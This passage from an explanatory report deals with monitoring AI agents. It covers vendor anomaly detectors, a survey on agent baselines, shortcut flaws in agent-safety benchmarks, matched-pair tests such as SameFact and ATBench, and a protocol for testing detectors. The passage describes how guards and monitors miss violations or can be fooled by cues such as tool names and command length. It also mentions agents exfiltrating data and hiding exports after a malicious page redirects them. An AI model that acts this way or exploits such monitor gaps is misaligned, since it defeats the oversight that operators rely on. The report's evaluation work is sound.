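Google has separate detectors that look for specific malicious activity. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists one for commands that search for passwords and keys, and another for tools that hide data inside harmless-looking files. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, Google's threat detection also covers connections to known malicious addresses. These detectors don't need a baseline, so they could catch an attack in a session that looks statistically normal. They would probably miss Thursday's export,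 which used an ordinary command and a legitimate supplier's address.

Agent Anomaly Detection works outside the agent's live execution, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't stop the call it is analysing. According to Help Net Security, developers can set thresholds for severity and probability, and have the application block later calls or stop a later turn when a finding exceeds them. That might interrupt the scraping partway through the catalogue, but it would be too late to stop an export that takes one call.

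### The Abnormal AI survey

How well companies could use such systems depends on whether they know what is normal for their agents and have time to investigate alerts. A November 2026 survey by the security vendor Abnormal AI covers both. It included 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew.

Abnormal AI reports that 46% of respondents called their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing baselines for agents. Geller (2026), in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, describes these respondents as unable to establish safe baselines, which is a slightly stronger claim. About two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective, so only about one in seven chose anything in between. Real ability is unlikely to be so sharply divided. Some respondents may have been thinking of a few agents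 with fixed jobs, and others of an unknown number of agents doing all kinds of work.

IT Brew reports that 87% of respondents said behavioural baselining was mostly or comprehensively operational in their organisation, while 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents. These figures are compatible because the first covers users and systems in general. Patricia Titus, an Abnormal AI security executive, told IT Brew that existing tools tend to focus on human behaviour and that companies often lack a good inventory of their agents.

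That explanation doesn't fit another result. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from *non-human identities*, the accounts that software uses, than from people. Yet Help Net Security reports that 76% maintained baselines for user sign-ins, and only about half did so for agents. Respondents may have been thinking of scheduled backups and other predictable software when they rated their preparedness. They may also have been overconfident, since the survey asked for opinions and didn't test how well they detected unusual behaviour.

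Just over half said that their organisation typically takes at least four hours to finish the investigation and repairs after detecting a behavioural anomaly. If each of the 38 daily alerts in the example took four hours of someone's work, the company would need 19 people working eight-hour days, or three with the ideal second check. The real workload is probably smaller, because the survey measured elapsed time, which may include waiting, and a false alert needs no repairs. The four-hour figure also covers anomalies of every kind, not only those involving agents.

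Two other surveys give a rough comparison. In Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026), 600 security chiefs estimated that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours and responding takes eight more. Insiders here include careless and malicious employees as well as agents. A survey specifically about agents, reported in SC Media's *65% of enterprises see AI agents acting outside of scope*, found that 32% of respondents could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes. That may still be too slow, because an agent can export a table in seconds.

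When Abnormal AI asked what prevented organisations from expanding their use of baselines, the most common answers were false positives and difficulty defining normal activity. These are probably linked, since a poor definition of normal produces more false alerts. Even so, 43% expected to spend more on behavioural monitoring for agents than for anything else over the next two years, while 14% chose connections between applications, the next most common answer.

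Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in these results. A month before it published the survey, it expanded its range of AI security products, adding one called AI Agent Security (Lagonsin, 2026, *Abnormal AI expands security suite with five products*). Security vendors, Trellix and Cequence, also sponsored the other two surveys. A finding that nearly half of companies can't tell what is normal for their agents helps advertise a product marketed as able to do so. This doesn't make the answers false, and a vendor gains little from publicising that 87% of its potential customers think their baselines already work.

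## Testing whether a detector uses context

The detection and false-positive rates in such calculations must be measured in a test, but a detector can do well on many tests without using context.

Suppose the company tests a detector on 500 bad sessions and 500 normal ones. The agent exported a table in 450 of the bad sessions and 50 of the normal ones. A detector that flags every export, whatever the task, classifies 90% of the sessions correctly, yet it would flag both Tuesday's export and Thursday's.

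### Shortcuts in published tests

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, looked for such shortcuts in three collections of agent behaviour that researchers use to test *guards*, models that approve or block an agent's actions. For one collection, with 1,220 steps from AgentDojo tasks, they built a detector that used only the tool's name. It returned whichever verdict was more common for that tool in the training data, and its F1 was 0.901. This worked because 40 of the 51 tools appeared only in safe steps or only in unsafe ones. When the test steps came from a field of work missing from the training data, F1 fell to 0.495, since few tools appeared in more than one field.

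In another collection, LinuxArena, attacks tended to contain shorter shell commands than honest work. Average command length alone separated the two with an area under the ROC curve of 0.910.

A detector can get a respectable F1 without looking at anything. If a share $\pi$ of the test cases is unsafe, a detector that always answers "unsafe" finds all of them with a precision of $\pi$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

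*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) applies this to R-Judge, a benchmark where 52.7% of records are unsafe. Labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 of 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested. On AgentHarm-Traj, the third collection that Demirkiran and Ernstberger examined, it gives an F1 of 0.836. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsafe cases flagged and the share of safe cases passed, avoids this problem because labelling every record unsafe scores 50%.

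A capable guard may not rely on a shortcut even when the data contains one. AgentHarm-Traj contains 16 groups of steps in which the same call, with the same arguments, is unsafe in one context and safe in another. TS-Guard, a model trained to judge tool calls, gave these calls an average risk score of 0.92 in the unsafe contexts and 0.41 in the safe ones. TS-Guard must have used some information besides the call, but it isn't clear from these scores what that information was.

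Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested whether a cue affects a guard by changing the cue and running the guard again. When they gave the tools meaningless names, Claude Haiku 4.5's block rate rose by 11 percentage points. It had already blocked every unsafe step, so the extra blocks were false alarms. As a placebo, they changed only the spacing of the input, and that didn't account for the effect. GPT-5.6 Luna's block rate rose by only 1 point, so a result for one model may not apply to another.

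### Matched pairs

A *matched pair* is two test cases with the same action and one difference in context that changes the correct verdict. Tuesday's and Thursday's exports don't quite qualify, because the assignment, the date and the earlier steps all differ. A stricter pair would use Tuesday's session twice and change only the address in the approval record. In one version, management has approved sending the customer table to the supplier's address, and in the other, to a different address.

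A detector that ignores context has to give both versions the same verdict, so it gets one right and one wrong and scores 50%. Random guessing also averages 50%, because a detector that flags the action with probability $q$ is right with probability $q$ on the bad version and $1-q$ on the good one.

The same argument applies to Canale and Soulis's behavioural twins, where the missing fact was the program's identity. On an ordinary workstation, one of their behavioural rules flagged a real coding agent, but it also flagged a code editor and the Windows shell for the same reason.

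A stricter measure counts only the pairs in which both verdicts are right. A detector that always gives the same action the same verdict then scores 0%, and one that chooses each verdict at random with equal probability scores 25% on average.

The company also needs pairs with the same context and different actions, because a detector can make the opposite mistake and score sessions by context alone. In the previous section's example of 18,000 daily sessions, maintenance had the highest base rate and support the lowest. A detector that ranks every maintenance session above every research session, and every research session above every support session, has an area under the ROC curve of 0.82 on those sessions. It uses no information about actions and does no better than chance within each type of work.

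*Out of Context* (2026) makes the related criticism that the area under the curve assumes one ranking of cases makes sense across all contexts. The measure therefore favours detectors that flag generally unusual behaviour over those that flag behaviour unusual for its context.

### SameFact

*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 matched pairs to measure how much a single safety-relevant fact changes a language model's response. In each pair, the task, the earlier observations and the proposed tool call are identical. The pairs cover code repositories, data transfers and access rights, with 100 pairs each, and divide equally among four kinds of fact, shown here with examples from the data transfers.

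| Kind of fact | Safe version | Unsafe version |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The delivery ledger has an entry for this copy and recipient | The ledger has no such entry |
| Constraint | The transfer rule includes delivery to this recipient | The rule excludes it |
| Effect | The copy contains regional totals | The copy contains individual medical fields |
| Scope or consent | The permitted use covers delivery to this recipient | The permitted use is internal analysis only |

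The researchers tested six models in three response formats. In the *judgement* format, the model answers "allow" or "block". In the *checkpoint* format, it acts as the agent but can only make the proposed call or stop. In the *open* format, it can also choose a different action. The researchers did not carry out any tool calls in any format.

*Sensitivity* is the difference that the changed fact makes to the response. For judgement it is

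$$\Delta_J = P(\text{block} \mid \text{unsafe}) - P(\text{block} \mid \text{safe})$$

and for the other two formats it is

$$\Delta = P(\text{proposed call} \mid \text{safe}) - P(\text{proposed call} \mid \text{unsafe})$$

Sensitivity is zero for a model that ignores the fact and 100 percentage points for one that always responds correctly. Qwen3.8-27B blocked 74.2% of the unsafe versions and 1.0% of the safe ones, and the difference gives a sensitivity of 73.2 points. Since half of the cases are unsafe, accuracy is $(1+\Delta_J)/2$, where $\Delta_J$ is the sensitivity written as a fraction, or 86.6% for Qwen.

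The next table gives sensitivities in percentage points.

| Model | Judgement, all pairs | Judgement, constraint | Judgement, scope or consent | Checkpoint, all pairs | Open, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 94.5 | 42.5 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 93.7 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 87.2 | 38.7 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.8 | 83.7 | 34.3 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
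| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 86.7 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 88.3 | 32.0 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

All six models used the context when asked for a judgement, but they missed many violations. They blocked at most 2% of the safe versions and let through 26% to 47% of the unsafe ones.

Every model responded much more strongly to explicit constraints than to limits on scope or consent. One possible reason is that a rule that "excludes" a recipient nearly gives the answer, while a record that permits "internal analysis only" requires the model to infer that sending the data to this recipient isn't internal analysis. Thursday's export is closer to the second case, because an approval for a migration doesn't usually list everything it doesn't cover.

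Sensitivity fell for every model when it chose an action freely. GLM blocked 59.4% of the unsafe calls as a judge but made 98.3% of them as an agent. The ranking of the kinds of fact by sensitivity also changed. Across the 24 combinations of model and kind of fact, the rank correlation with judgement was 0.82 for the checkpoint format and 0.47 for the open one. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will respect a limit just because the same model recognises violations of it.

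To find out why the formats differ, Chen and colleagues varied the instructions and the available actions separately. Telling the models that they were at a checkpoint, where their response was only a recorded decision, raised sensitivity in all six, by 8 to 29 points. Removing the option to choose a different action raised sensitivity by 20 points in DeepSeek and lowered it by 6 in Gemma, though models hardly ever chose a different action when they could. The checkpoint instructions differed in several ways, so it's unclear from this experiment which wording mattered.

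Some of the missed violations may be due to faulty pairs, so even a perfect judge might fall short of 100 points. Two people independently checked 120 pairs and agreed that the unsafe version contained the intended violation in only 107. Most of their disagreements were between "pass" and "unclear", and nobody resolved them.

SameFact tests language models' responses, not deployed anomaly detectors. The models had no record of past sessions and received the decisive fact in a short description of the situation. A real detector may have to find a fact such as an approval among thousands of tickets, or may have no access to it. The judgement results are still relevant to detectors that use a language model for a second check, since that model makes the same kind of judgement. Stronger models than the six tested might do better.

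### ATBench

SameFact examines one decision at a time. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour in a complete trajectory. It has 503 safe and 497 unsafe trajectories, averaging nine turns each.

Software generated all of them. It first selected a source of risk, a type of failure and a type of harm, along with some tools from a pool of 2,084. A planner then wrote an outline, and language models filled in the user's requests, the tool calls, the results and the agent's replies. A safe and an unsafe variant can share an outline. The agent fails in the unsafe variant. In the safe one, either there is no risk or the agent resists or handles it.

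These paired variants aren't strictly matched, because the agent's actions can differ between them. In one safe trajectory, a user asks the agent to collect advice from Reddit on mixing chemicals and send it by text message. The agent gathers the advice but declines to send it because the sources are unverified. A detector could mark this trajectory as safe from the refusal alone.

Some of the longer trajectories reverse SameFact's design. The first part sets up something harmless, such as a permission, and a later step makes it dangerous. Both variants share this setup, then diverge when the agent acts on it or refuses. This tests whether a detector can recognise a dangerous action several turns after its cause, but not whether it can tell apart identical actions in different contexts.

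Two of five reviewers from Li and colleagues' research team checked each trajectory by hand, and a third settled disagreements. They changed only five of the 1,000 safe-or-unsafe labels, but made 165 corrections to the more detailed labels. So few safe-or-unsafe changes could mean that the original labels were very good, or that the reviewers accepted them because they were already there, as people tend to do. It would have been a better test to have the reviewers label the trajectories without seeing the original labels. Three other people did something like this for the detailed labels of 50 unsafe trajectories. They agreed with the benchmark on the source of risk in 85% of cases and on the type of failure in 67%.

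GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 of the 17 models tested, at 76.7%. Ten of the models scored below 66.4%, the F1 from always answering "unsafe". Gemini 3 Flash had a slightly lower F1 than GPT-5.4 (74.9%) but higher accuracy (76.4% compared with 73.7%). Their precision and recall imply that GPT-5.4 flagged about 40% of the safe trajectories and Gemini 3 Flash about 18%. When bad sessions are rare, that difference matters far more than two points of F1, though both rates would be too high to be usable.

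The models were much worse at explaining what had gone wrong. GPT-5.4 named the right source of risk for 33.6% of the unsafe trajectories and the right type of failure for 13.5%. A small model trained on similar trajectories, AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B, reached 46.8% and 16.5%. A contextual anomaly detector may likewise reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason and then fail on the next case.

### Who decides what was normal

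All of these scores depend on correct labels. Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on machine learning for network security, describes a *semantic gap* between statistical abnormality and operational meaning. A detector can report that traffic differs from the usual pattern, but network operators need to know whether it is an attack, a fault or a new legitimate use.

If annotators label an action "abnormal" because it is rare in the log, a detector can score well on the test by counting how often actions occur, without using context. Flagging the company's legitimate first migration would then count as a true positive.

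*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses authorisation instead. For each of its 201 office tasks, it lists the changes the user has authorised, and a program flags every other change, apart from minor bookkeeping. This makes the labels easy to reproduce. The paper presents the list as an auditable default that may not be the right boundary in every case, and notes that a flagged change is non-compliant but not necessarily harmful.

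In one task, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage. Adding a comment to the linked internal ticket counts as a violation, even though some companies would expect the agent to add one. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs contained an unauthorised change. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the benchmark counts any change as a violation unless the agent has asked for clarification.

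Other tests draw the boundary elsewhere. In one ATBench example, a user asks for a report on a company's active users, with internal data "enriched with external sources". The agent sends an employee's email address to an outside lookup service. ATBench labels this unsafe because the agent disclosed the address without confirmation, but the lookup could be what the user asked for. A detector that classifies it as authorised would lose marks, and the score wouldn't show that the disagreement is about policy.

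The company should therefore write down its policy before anyone labels a session. The people who know what a task requires, such as the engineer in charge of migrations, should help write it. The detector's developers shouldn't settle unclear cases alone, because they might favour the detector.

To label the two exports correctly, annotators need to see the assignment and the approval record as well as the database log. If they have the approval record and the detector doesn't, some cases will be impossible for the detector to classify reliably, and these should be reported separately. Annotators also need to be able to answer "cannot tell", or they will guess when records are missing.

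A reviewer who knows that a transfer went to a thief may think the agent's decision was worse than it was at the time. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) judge each action by the policy and the state of the systems when the agent took it. An export made with approval on Tuesday therefore stays acceptable even if management withdraws the approval on Wednesday. Their benchmark also pairs attacks with "safe twins", matched cases in which the policy permits the action, so an agent that refuses everything doesn't score well.

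A benchmark may label whole tasks but score the detector on individual steps. In AgentHarm-Traj, each step gets its label from the file it comes from, so every step of a harmful task counts as unsafe. If the first step of such a task is an ordinary web search, a detector that passes it is marked wrong, though it has arguably judged the step correctly. Long tasks also affect the score more because they contribute more steps. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger gave each task equal weight, TS-Guard's F1 dropped from 0.902 to 0.719.

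### What artificial anomalies leave out

Real misconduct is scarce, so most test sets contain artificial cases, including those used to test TraceAegis and TrajAD. *CatchBench* (2026) plants known faults in real agent traces, following a practice from research on anomalies in networks of linked data. The advantage is that the exact location of each fault is known and was chosen without using a detector.

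However, the designers can plant only faults they have thought of. They may also choose faults that are easy to insert, such as an irrelevant tool call, over those that are hard to notice. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that an omission barely changes the shape of a run, because what remains looks like ordinary text and tool use.

A planted fault may also lack its usual consequences. An agent that exports data because a malicious web page told it to may later hide the export or mention it in a message, but pasting an export into a normal run leaves the later steps unchanged. A detector could learn to spot where the export was inserted. In many benchmarks, the normal cases are also artificial and may lack the expired approvals, mislabelled tickets and half-finished work that cause false alarms in practice.

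There is some evidence that artificial data can still be useful for training. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 generated trajectories, and its accuracy on R-Judge, which uses records of real agent interactions, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. But tests on artificial data may overstate how well a detector works. Liang and Parthasarathy's contextual detector did much worse on real anomalies than on planted ones. The two kinds of anomaly came from different data sets, so the planting may not explain the whole difference, but a company should expect real cases to be harder.

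### A test protocol

No published test described here covers everything a company needs to know. The following procedure combines their better features.

1. Write matched pairs for each variable that the detector is supposed to use, such as the assignment, the user and the approval record. SameFact's 75 pairs for each kind of fact gave margins of error of about 10 percentage points for judgement, so a smaller set would reveal only large differences. Two people who didn't write the pairs should label them independently, and unclear pairs should be rewritten or dropped. Add control pairs in which an irrelevant fact changes, such as the ticket number, and check that the verdict stays the same.

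2. Keep some agents and some task types out of the training data entirely. This prevents a detector from succeeding by memorising which tools are suspicious in which kind of work. If the detector needs a baseline for each agent, give it the new agent's first 200 sessions and test it on later ones. Test it without those sessions as well, to find out whether it reports that it has no basis for judgement.

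3. Split the remaining data by time, with training sessions before a certain date and test sessions after it. The later period should include a change of model or prompt. A random split can put near-copies of one job on both sides. Duplicates can be common, as in LinuxArena's public sample, where 918 records with shell commands contained only 576 different sequences of actions.

4. Report the results for each context separately, with the number of sessions behind each figure. Count sessions as well as tool calls, so that a few long runs don't dominate the result. A single average could conceal a detector that works in database maintenance and fails in customer support.

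5. Measure false positives on ordinary sessions, since half of the cases in matched pairs are bad. At a false-positive rate of 0.2%, it takes about 12,500 normal sessions to produce 25 false alarms, which is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 40%. A clean result on 300 sessions would still be compatible with a rate of 1%, or 180 false alerts a day at this company. Then calculate the precision for several plausible base rates.

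6. Remove one context variable at a time and repeat the tests. If a pair differs only in the approval record, a detector without that record should fall to 50%. If it still separates the two versions, they must differ in something else, and the pair is faulty. On ordinary sessions, the drop in performance shows how much the detector relies on the variable. A small drop may mean only that another variable carries the same information, as a task label and the text of the ticket often do, so the company should also remove such variables together. Where possible, it should retrain the detector after each removal, because a blank field that never occurred in training could disrupt the scores by itself.
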